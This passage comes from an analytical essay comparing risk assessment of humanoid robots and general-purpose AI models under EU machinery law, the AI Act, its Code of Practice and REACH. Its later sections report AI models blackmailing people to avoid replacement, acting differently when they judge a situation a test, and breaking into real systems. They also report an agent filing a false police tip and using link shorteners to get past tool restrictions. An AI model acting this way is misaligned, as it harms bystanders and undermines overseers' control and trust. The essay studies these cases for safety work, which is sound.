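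The maker could let the robot stand still near people and accept a small chance that it falls. This would make the robot more useful, but the maker would need good evidence of how often it falls while standing, and could no longer claim that a physical limit prevents harm.

### The case for purpose-built machines

If a general-purpose machine keeps so little of its generality, a household might be better off with several simpler machines. David Brandt, technology chief of the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, argues in *Beyond human imitation* that designers should fit a machine's shape to its job, as they do with vacuum cleaners and dishwashers. He would require the function that prevents falls to meet at least performance level c in a controlled workplace, and level e, the highest, in complex environments where a fall could cause a serious injury.

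Brandt also argues that a humanoid with about 200 joint movements cannot match the reliability of an arm with six. If each joint movement had a 99.9% chance of lasting a year, the arm would have a 99.4% chance of running the year without a fault, and the humanoid 82%. But 200 is high. The Unitree G1 that Fraunhofer IPA tested has 43, including its hands, which would give about 96%. Universal Robots sells a competing product, but this does not weaken the argument about falls. The more serious objection is that, as Prather and Keller point out, a failure rate per hour may not be the right measure of balance. But without an accepted alternative, a maker cannot show that its robot meets an equally strict standard.

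Humanoid makers reply that homes and workplaces already suit the human body. A robot with arms and legs can use existing tools, doors and shelves, and one machine might replace several that would each stand idle most of the day. Agility accepts that people need much stronger protection in public places and homes than in factories, so its plan is to begin in controlled workplaces and collect evidence there before moving to shops, hospitals and eventually homes. Other makers are working on sensors. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes an Italian humanoid with a skin that detects touch, pressure and nearby objects, as well as separate safety controls. Its maker plans to test it in a shipyard in early 2027.

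Agility's plan is sensible, but evidence from factories will transfer only in part. Years of work in warehouses can show how often a leg motor fails or how well a robot sits down when someone approaches, but will provide little evidence about how it will deal with toddlers or with bleach in a lemonade bottle. The reply is also stronger for a warehouse, where one humanoid can move between several assessed jobs, than for a flat where the robot isn't allowed to cook, clean with chemicals or work near the people who live there. A dishwasher's locked door keeps people away from the knives and very hot water inside, so its designers never had to teach it to recognise a knife.

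## Assessing a general-purpose AI model whose uses cannot be listed

European Union lawmakers had the same difficulty with software. The first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, classified AI systems by intended purpose, so a program for filtering job applications was high-risk and a spam filter was not. This approach comes from product safety law, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) describes it as an awkward fit for ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, which have no single purpose. The same model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants.

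A commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes that general-purpose models were not in that draft. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and lawmakers eventually gave the models behind such products their own chapter. That chapter, which departs from the Act's reliance on intended purpose, has applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The duties for most systems that are high-risk because of their purpose start more than two years later, on 2 December 2027.

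### How the Act defines a use, and a model without one

Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system's intended purpose is the use its provider has in mind for it, together with the setting and conditions of that use. The provider is the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Its intentions are those in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, whereas in machinery law only the instructions count. An advertisement in which a robot hands tea to an elderly man would make serving tea part of the intended purpose under the AI Act's wording, but would only make that use easier to foresee under the Machinery Regulation.

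Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The machinery definition has no equivalent of "interaction with other systems". This interaction matters for a model that reads emails or web pages, because an attacker can hide instructions in them. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* includes it among the techniques for getting past a provider's safeguards.

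White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that the definition of misuse does not specify whether the provider's, the customer's or someone else's intention counts. The definition of intended purpose resolves most of this because it names the provider. Some doubt remains when a customer builds a new product on the system and has its own plans for it.

A general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into other firms' products. How the developer sells it makes no difference. Because the definition requires generality, it avoids the kind of doubt that exists over whether a humanoid has a "specific application" and so counts as a machine.

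A firm that builds a product on the model is a downstream provider. Its product is an AI system, and the ordinary rules on intended purpose apply to it. The European Commission says the existing definitions also cover AI agents, which use a model both to answer questions and to carry out tasks with software tools.

### A threshold based on computing power

Providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk have extra duties. A systemic risk must be specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities", significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products that use the model. A model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. Read literally, this standard rises as better models appear, so a model could fall below it without becoming any safer.

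The Act also has a fixed number. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication. A common approximation for language models is

> C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion word fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and stays just below the line. With 120 billion parameters it would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and cross it. A provider can argue that a model above the line lacks the capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

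The amount of computation used to train a model, like a robot's weight, can be known before its uses are. But a robot's weight directly causes damage if the robot falls, while computation only tends to increase with a model's ability. It can therefore be used to determine who must do an assessment, but not as a substitute for one.

Providers of models above the threshold must notify the European Commission. According to the Commission, they must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, partly by evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure.

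### When a customer changes the purpose

A company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a high-risk provider, even if it has not modified the software. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of a firm where someone starts screening CVs with Copilot although Microsoft has forbidden it. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become high-risk providers without realising.

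Machinery law has no such rule for a new request to the example robot. The AI Act's rule would not help much in a flat, because the Act defines a deployer as a person or body using the system, but excludes personal, non-professional use. The rule also applies only when the new purpose is on the high-risk list.

A ban in the terms of use has more effect here than a disclaimer has for a robot maker. When a customer turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the customer becomes its new provider, and the original provider must normally give it information and technical help. The original provider doesn't have to do this if it has clearly ruled out such a change, so the customer has a provider's duties without the help it needs to carry them out.

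A downstream firm can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. In May 2025, White & Case asked how much fine-tuning would create a new model with a new provider. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission gave a rough threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. Fine-tuning a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations to pass that threshold, which few downstream firms could afford.

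The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the risk has changed. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Under the guideline, someone who did this would not become the provider of a new model.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

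The Act's duties on systemic risk are short and general. The details are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which providers can follow to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full risk assessment. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company carries out this assessment before major decisions such as releasing a new model or a significant update.

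To identify the risks, the company has to consider four dangers for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also has to look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. In doing so, it considers the model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (the tools and access it has, such as a web browser).

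The company then builds scenarios that describe how each risk could lead to harm. For cyberattacks, a scenario might involve someone with little technical skill using the model to lock a hospital's records. The attacker has to get access to the model, get past its refusals, find a flaw in the hospital's software, write the attack and keep it running long enough to do damage. Testers can examine each step separately. Much like a task in the assessment of a moulding machine, the scenario gives them a sequence of events in which to look for harm.

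Testers can evaluate the model with question sets, practical tasks, attempts to defeat its safeguards, or trials that compare people with and without access to the model. The company combines the results with outside information, such as research papers and past incidents, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

Before deciding whether the risk is acceptable, the company defines tiers of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the tier the model has reached. The company also leaves a safety margin, because the model may be able to do more than the tests show. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Examples of safeguards in BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* include filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour and releasing the model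 in stages.

Before release, the company gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the assessment. After release, it collects information from users and outside researchers and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death. It reviews its framework at least every 12 months.

| Machinery step | Step in the Code | What stands in for the use |
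|---|---|---|
| Set the limits | Describe the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances | The model itself |
| Identify hazards | Identify systemic risks and write scenarios | Four named dangers, and a search for others |
| Estimate risk | Evaluate the model and estimate the harm | The most that a capable user could get out of it |
| Evaluate risk | Apply the acceptance criteria | Tiers of ability |
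| Reduce risk | Add safety and security measures | Safeguards that apply to every request |
| Go round again | Monitor, report and review | Incidents, updates and a yearly date |

The Code does not need a list of tasks because it starts from the harm, an approach ISO would call top-down. This is practical because the Code covers only large-scale harm, and there are few ways for a language model to contribute to thousands of deaths. Ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice to one person, mostly fall under the rules for particular products. A robot maker cannot narrow the search in this way, because its assessment must cover injuries to one person, such as a scalded child, and there are far more ways to scald a child at home than to make a nuclear weapon.

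The Code's provision for "similarly safe or safer models" would transfer to robots quite well. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a section on it in a template for company frameworks based mainly on the Code. A provider can do a lighter assessment if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the full process. The Code compares what the models can do, whereas the comparison in ISO 12100 depends on a comparable use. A maker could likewise compare two humanoids by mass, joint strength, speed and rate of falling, at least for hazards that come from the robot's body.

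### Asking what a model could do at most

Large AI companies were already working this way before the Code. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework that lists dangerous abilities in advance and ties them to safeguards. The central idea of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's existing safeguards are no longer enough.

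A model reaches one of these thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Assessors applying a capability threshold consider how much harm the most dangerous use could do if someone intended it. Unlike in the sum for the robot, they do not need to know how often each use occurs, such as how many customers will ask about weapons.

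Anthropic had to apply this threshold in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a pre-release trial in which people tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The groups were small, and someone with a good written plan would still be far from having a weapon.

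After testing Opus 4, Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It released the model with the stricter safeguards as a provisional precaution. One set of safeguards made the model harder to steal, and the other narrowly targeted weapons-related uses. Anthropic expected the second set to block very few ordinary requests.

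When Anthropic lacked the evidence to tell whether a model had reached the threshold, it treated the model as if it had. The stopping rules and clean test runs for the example robot need the same default, in which an unproven claim of safety counts as a failed one. The precaution was much easier for Anthropic, however. Few customers want help with nerve gas, so blocking it loses the company little business, whereas a robot that treats every unfamiliar bottle as poison can't do a large part of its job.

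Assessing a model only at release misses the new uses people find between releases. As of October 2026, Anthropic's policy was to publish risk reports every three to six months as well, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). A robot maker that never hears what new things owners ask their robots to do could likewise assess risk on a fixed schedule.

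### How far the result depends on the testers

A test of the most a model can do is only as good as the testers' attempt to bring out its abilities, which is called elicitation. They can reword the request, add examples, fine-tune the model, give it better tools or let it try many times.

Suppose a dangerous task has ten steps, all of which have to work, and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. The table shows what happens if the testers let the model retry a failed step, assuming that it can tell when a step has failed and that the attempts are independent.

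| Attempts allowed per step | Chance of completing a step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 11% |
| 2 | 96% | 66% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 92% |

If the company's threshold is success in half of all runs, the model is well below it in the first row and above it in the second, without any retraining. A tester who skips the retries would report that the model is safe to release, but a customer could add retries in an afternoon.

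In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a trained model, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They estimated that most of these techniques improved results on a relevant test as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. The techniques usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. This also weakens the case for a threshold based on computing power, because the techniques add very little to the total it measures.

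Success in such a test is strong evidence that the model can do the task. Failure could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find the right approach. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tried to distinguish these two explanations in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the ability existed and had good demonstrations to train on. Testers looking for an ability that no expert has yet shown would have neither advantage.

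The rule of three does not help either, because someone who wants to misuse a model does not choose prompts at random and will keep trying until one works. After 3,000 failed attempts, the testers know that another attempt of the same kind will probably fail too, but they cannot put a limit on the chance that a cleverer one will work. The Code therefore calls for companies to try at least as hard as the attackers in their scenarios realistically could. No test of the model can confirm that they have done so, because that depends on a judgement about the testers and the attackers.

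### Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

Capability tests are meant to find the most a model can do, so they can't be expected to show what it will usually do. Propensity tests are meant to show that, but a model, unlike a moulding machine, may behave differently when the situation looks like a test.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) put models into invented office situations where they could reach a goal or avoid replacement by doing something harmful. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs where it classified the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those where it classified it as a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, but a tester who saw only the second group would have badly underestimated how often the model resorted to blackmail.

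Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Later case studies by its researchers describe other conduct, such as altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript. The assessor has to ask whether a better score on a known test carries over to situations that nobody used in training.

The cyberattack tests of 2026 produced a different kind of evidence because some of their targets turned out to be real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the exercises. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

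The false instructions may not fully explain the attacks. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked after one transcript was edited to make it clearer that the targets were real, even though the model wrote that real harm was now more likely. Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also points out that the models kept to the assigned exercise and never tried to hide what they had done. Both points are reasonable, but describing ordinary use this way means predicting what customers will ask for, and some customers do use models to test network security.

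The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience without any configuration error. It gave Mythos 5 an exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

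In both cases the models ran without the safeguards used in the released versions. This is the right way to measure a model's maximum capability, just as an engineer might switch off a robot's speed limit to measure how hard its arm can hit. But the engineer would first clear people from the room. A capability test is also a use of the model, with its own surroundings and bystanders, so it needs limits like any other use.

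Finding these incidents also depended heavily on effort after the event. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cyberattack tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this scan missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no chance to attack anything, so three in 141,000, or one in 47,000, is closer to a useful rate than four in 481 million. Even that rate applies only to tests of cyberattacks.

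### Learning the mix of uses after release

A company that has released a model can find out what people do with it, and so can measure the shares in the robot's sum that nobody could list beforehand.

The largest public study of ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere. By July 2025, about 700 million weekly users were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. Automated classifiers sorted a sample from about 1.1 million conversations, so that no researcher read them. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year.

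Anthropic's researchers found a very different mix of uses for Claude. In *Which Economic Tasks Are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues matched millions of conversations to a US government list of work tasks, and 37% belonged to computing and mathematical jobs. The two studies used different categories, so the gap between 4% and 37% is not exact, but it is large enough to show that two models in the same legal category, with broadly similar abilities, can have quite different uses. An assessor who relied on usage figures from a competitor's product could misjudge the share of a given use several-fold.

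A small share can also be a large number of messages. At 18 billion messages a week, 1.9% is about 340 million. Rare uses may matter most, as with the hot liquids, and they barely show up even in a sample of this size. A use that makes up one message in a million would come to 18,000 messages a week, but a sample of 1.1 million would contain only about one of them.

The OpenAI study covered consumer accounts and left out some of the people an assessor would worry about most. It excluded users who gave their age as under 18 and those who had opted out of having their messages used for training. There were good privacy reasons for this, but a maker of home robots that studied its customers the same way would have no information about what children ask for.

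Outside researchers can now use data about Claude to study their own questions. Anthropic describes a programme in which partners design an analysis, test it on a public collection of chatbot conversations and then run it on conversations with Claude. Anthropic's staff gave technical help and checked proposals for legal risk, but say they did not steer the research towards flattering results. The programme is a partial check because Anthropic still controls the data.

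Studies of conversations are also less informative about agents. A request such as "sort out my expenses" counts as one use, but an agent may take a hundred actions to carry it out, and any one of them may cause harm. To assess an agent, the company has to record the agent's actions as well as the user's request.

### An agent on real websites

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case, though it had none. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. The site had marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The police learned of it 81 days later, when Anthropic told them.

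The AI Act's two categories of use do not fit this event well. Sending false tips was not the intended purpose, and no person was misusing the model. The testers had asked for something broad and harmless, and the model chose an action that suited the page. In the Code's terms, the cause was a propensity combined with an affordance, the ability to submit forms on a live website. But an assessor working from the Code's four named dangers would not have anticipated a false police tip, and the harm was far too small to count as a systemic risk. The event also does not obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires something like a death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights law.

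The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026. Some involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world effects of the cases it has found as minimal, and considers them much less serious than the break-ins. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task, instead of stopping. That explanation fits a model getting past a paywall better than it fits the police form, because on Fortune's account nobody had set limits on the task and there was no restriction to work around.

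Nobody could have listed every website and every task in advance, but an agent has only a few basic commands, such as opening an address, filling in a form, submitting it and running a program. An analyst could have applied the questions of System-Theoretic Process Analysis to each command, as with the robot's grip and walk. Asking when "submit" would be the wrong command leads quickly to the case of a form that real people will read. The left column below lists Anthropic's four categories, and the right column gives suggested limits that would apply to any task.

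| What Claude did | A limit that does not depend on the task |
|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | The test computer can connect only to servers that belong to the test |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | The browser can read live pages but cannot submit anything to them |
| Got round a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee | The tool opens only addresses that the testers have approved |
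| Used link-shortening services to get round limits in its fetch tool | The tool checks where a link finally leads before opening it |

Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic took a broader measure, cutting off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can guarantee control over its agents. Like the fence around a factory robot arm, this works even for tasks that nobody has thought of. But for now, those evaluations cannot show how Claude behaves on live websites, where customers will continue to use it.

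## Whether something can be judged safe apart from its use

People who set a speed limit for a robot or a capability threshold for an AI model assume they can judge part of the system's safety before they know how it will be used. Many safety engineers reject that assumption because the same system can be harmless in one place and deadly in another. If they are right, a maker that cannot list its robot's tasks cannot honestly call the robot safe.

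### Why the setting matters

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued for decades that safety belongs to a whole system. *Safety as a System Property* (2009), a blog post on clinical safety, presents her 1995 article describing safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts work together. Her later column in Communications of the ACM compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun, its reliability and the pull of the trigger are the same in both places, but the level of safety differs. She also cites a software guidance component that worked safely in the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, which exploded and lost its satellites. Leveson concludes that analysts can trace a system's hazards back to its parts, but cannot show that a system is safe by showing that each part is.

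One objection is that some hazards can be identified without knowing where a thing will be used. We know that a rifle can kill and a water pistol can't, wherever they are. In the terms of machinery safety, the rifle's hazard is the same everywhere, but its risk depends on the location. Leveson acknowledges such hazards in her column, using the example of a valve whose sharp edges can cut anyone who handles it, but replies that they matter much less than the valve's role in, say, a release of radiation. That is a good answer for a valve, which is a small part of a power station. It is weaker for a humanoid in a flat, where a 66 kg body that can topple over is one of the main hazards of the whole system.

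Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies the same tradition to AI. Assessors need a defined set of conditions in which to look for hazards. General-purpose models come without one, and they have too many possible applications for their risk to be evaluated. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operating domain from automated driving and assessing the model separately for each intended use. The proposed domain covers the application, the people involved, the ways harm or an attack could occur, legally protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the organisation's assets. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle.

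The difficulty is finding someone to assess each use. A firm that builds a hospital chatbot can assess that one use, but the model's supplier cannot do so for every customer, and a person asking a chatbot about chest pains won't. Khlaaf replies that assessors shouldn't presume they must first evaluate a model for every conceivable task. That is reasonable if the supplier can restrict the model to uses someone has assessed. The aviation comparison also gives some support to the view that a model can be judged safe apart from its use, since an aircraft's certification covers matters such as its weight, speed and flying conditions, but not its destinations or why its passengers are travelling.

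Later work raises two practical problems with operating domains. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out that a domain depends on people's understanding of how conditions vary. A learned controller may be sensitive to a difference nobody would think to write down, such as the pattern on a carpet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the supplier of a language model may update it outside the system owner's control, so the assessed version may no longer be the one in use.

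Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) add a political argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on what society gets in return, which nobody can weigh without knowing the application. They object that AI companies leave the application vague and decide for themselves how much risk is tolerable. They contrast this with the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr's view that a technologist's role in a democracy ended with measuring the risk. The objection applies to capability thresholds even if the tests behind them are excellent, because companies largely write the thresholds themselves.

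### What a model cannot know about a request

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) concentrate on misuse. They argue from the premises that the harm in an output often depends on facts outside it, and that an attacker can keep those facts from the model. For example, a phishing email may tell someone to open an attachment before an urgent deadline, just as an honest email might. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all.

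They therefore want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, to be placed where attacks arrive. A provider can also review an account's history, since hundreds of requests reveal more about a person's purpose than one does. They accept a few exceptions, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that safety measures sometimes make sense in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system, so a blanket rule is unhelpful. The choice depends largely on how much legitimate use a refusal would block. Suppose one in 10,000 requests for an email comes from a criminal. Refusing them all would block 9,999 honest requests to stop one attack. If half the requests for a nerve agent recipe came from people with bad intentions, refusing them all would block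 only one honest request for each bad one. Refusal would then be sensible, even though the model still can't distinguish honest requests from malicious ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of trade-off in a footnote that calls a blanket refusal to generate nude images worthwhile.

Some argue that a narrow filter for weapons questions would miss most of what a bioterrorist would ask, because most of those questions are about ordinary biology. This seriously limits filters, and Rescorla (2026) likewise concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users isn't practical. But a filter can stop people who need the model to explain the dangerous step, and an assessor can count that as a reduction in risk without calling the model safe.

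There is some experimental evidence that harm to the user depends on context. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models general questions about health and money. OpenAI's o3 scored the answers for safety on a scale from 1 to 7. For a generic user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When o3 also had the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few vulnerabilities, they scored 5 to 6. Including as many as five personal facts in the question did not fully close the gap.

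The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers did not formally validate o3's scores against human judgements, and o3 may be more likely to flag dangers when it has just been given a list of someone's troubles. A drop is still believable, because advice to skip breakfast, for example, may suit a healthy adult but endanger someone who takes insulin.

### Judging a model by what it could do

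In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argue for assessing a model's capabilities whatever its application. Their argument covers only extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers cannot fully predict which abilities a model will acquire in training, and a model with dangerous enough abilities could cause harm even in an apparently low-risk application, such as a homework helper that can break into a power company's network. Shevlane and colleagues would therefore treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals of its own.

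One objection is that capability also depends on the setting. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a definition under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Whether it would succeed depends on what it has to work with. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that internet access makes a model more capable, including at causing harm. An audit in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output is affected by search access and by how people use the model, for example through a programming interface or a finished product, in ways that accuracy scores do not capture.

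Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without added tools, which addresses most of the difficulty of judging a model's safety apart from its use. Testers can give the model the best tools an attacker is likely to have, but not tools that don't exist yet. The paper lists this among the limits of evaluation.

The argument is harder to defend when someone reverses it and infers safety from a missing capability. Google DeepMind did this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated setting. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have some awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked this combination.

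Six outside reviewers examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found that DeepMind had not established that causing serious harm requires exceptional stealth, and gave two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases the damage came from access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary checks, without anyone having to hide anything.

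CrowdStrike is a much better example than Knight Capital. Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm, while they put CrowdStrike's cost in the UK alone at $2 billion or more. Both events were accidents, so they don't directly show what a saboteur could do, but if a bad change can pass the checks by accident, someone could also get one through deliberately. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome, so nobody can say how much damage a single bad change could do.

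This criticism does not refute Shevlane and colleagues. They propose treating a model with dangerous abilities as dangerous, which is different from treating a model without them as safe. They also leave accidents caused by incompetence to other kinds of test.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release and gave the model to about 50 industry partners to strengthen their defences, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Anthropic could decide that general release was unsafe without a list of uses, but it had to consider the setting to decide who could have the model. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2* explains that the company would monitor partners' requests without blocking them, so that the partners could do their work, but would block dangerous requests in a general release.

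Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects that such restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and leave infrastructure unprotected. OODA Loop considers the restrictions temporary because other developers will catch up, and points to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese firm Z.ai's downloadable GLM-5.2. Both objections concern how to respond to the capability, and neither disputes the finding that it is dangerous. The episode also fits part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since they wanted testers to warn of new abilities early so that others could prepare defences. But their 2024 judgement that openly released models added little cybersecurity risk needs to be reassessed for models this capable.

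### Judging a robot by what it cannot do

A physical bound supports a stronger claim than a capability test. Let H(x, c) be the worst harm that a thing x could do in a setting c. The worst it could do anywhere is

> B(x) = the maximum of H(x, c) over all settings c.

If B is low enough, the thing is acceptably safe in every setting, and nobody has to list the settings. This is compatible with Leveson's view because B takes every setting into account. The problem is determining B.

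An engineer can put an upper limit on some kinds of harm a robot can do. If its motor cannot push with more than 50 newtons, no task will make it push harder, and this limit can help to show that the robot is safe in one respect. A tester who gets a model to do something dangerous learns only that the worst case is at least that bad, so a capability test is much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

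A robot maker can use the premise in Leveson's column that physical harm usually requires physical energy. A robot that never had enough energy to injure anyone could not hurt people by hitting them or falling on them, even in a nursery.

But a robot can also release energy that it did not supply. Lifting a litre of water by one metre takes about 10 joules. If the water is at 90 °C, it gives off about 220,000 joules as it cools to body temperature, more than 400 times the energy of the example robot's fall. Turning on a gas hob takes even less energy, and a bottle of bleach can poison someone without a large release of energy. ISO's shift in 2025 from collaborative robots to collaborative applications reflects the same difficulty of judging a robot's safety apart from its use.

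The maker can respond by also limiting what the robot may lift and reach, but limits on heat and poison work only as well as the robot's sensors and recognition. A force limit therefore justifies the claim that a robot will not hurt anyone by hitting them, and the maker should not claim more.

Software can have a similar bound if its outputs can't trigger anything dangerous. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system that can only label a picture "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however capable the model inside it is. The essay rightly attributes this safety to the system's design, since the same two labels could be dangerous if someone connected them to a factory gate. Limiting the number of possible outputs limits harm only if the designer also controls what those outputs trigger.

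### How chemicals law handles an unlisted use

Chemical suppliers have long sold products whose uses they can't fully list. European Union law separates the harm a substance can do from the risk in a particular use. A supplier classifies the substance by its own properties, such as being corrosive, poisonous or flammable, and the classification is the same whether the buyer uses it to clean drains or make soap.

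The assessment of risk comes afterwards and does depend on use. The outline of the EU's REACH regulation on REACH Online, a website that reproduces the law, puts the health hazard assessment before the exposure assessment. For many substances, the assessor derives a no-effect level, the exposure that people should not exceed, and compares it with the exposure expected in each use:

> risk ratio = estimated exposure / no-effect level.

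A ratio above 1 means the use needs more protection. Suppose the level is 10 milligrams per cubic metre of air. A sealed tank that exposes workers to 0.5 milligrams has a ratio of 0.05, while spraying the same substance in a small room might expose them to 40 milligrams, for a ratio of 4. The supplier describes the conditions for safe use in an exposure scenario and passes it to customers.

Customers sometimes want to use the substance in another way. REACH Online's *Article 37* and *Article 38* set out what happens next:

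1. The customer, if it is a business, may describe the new use to the supplier in writing and ask for it to be included.
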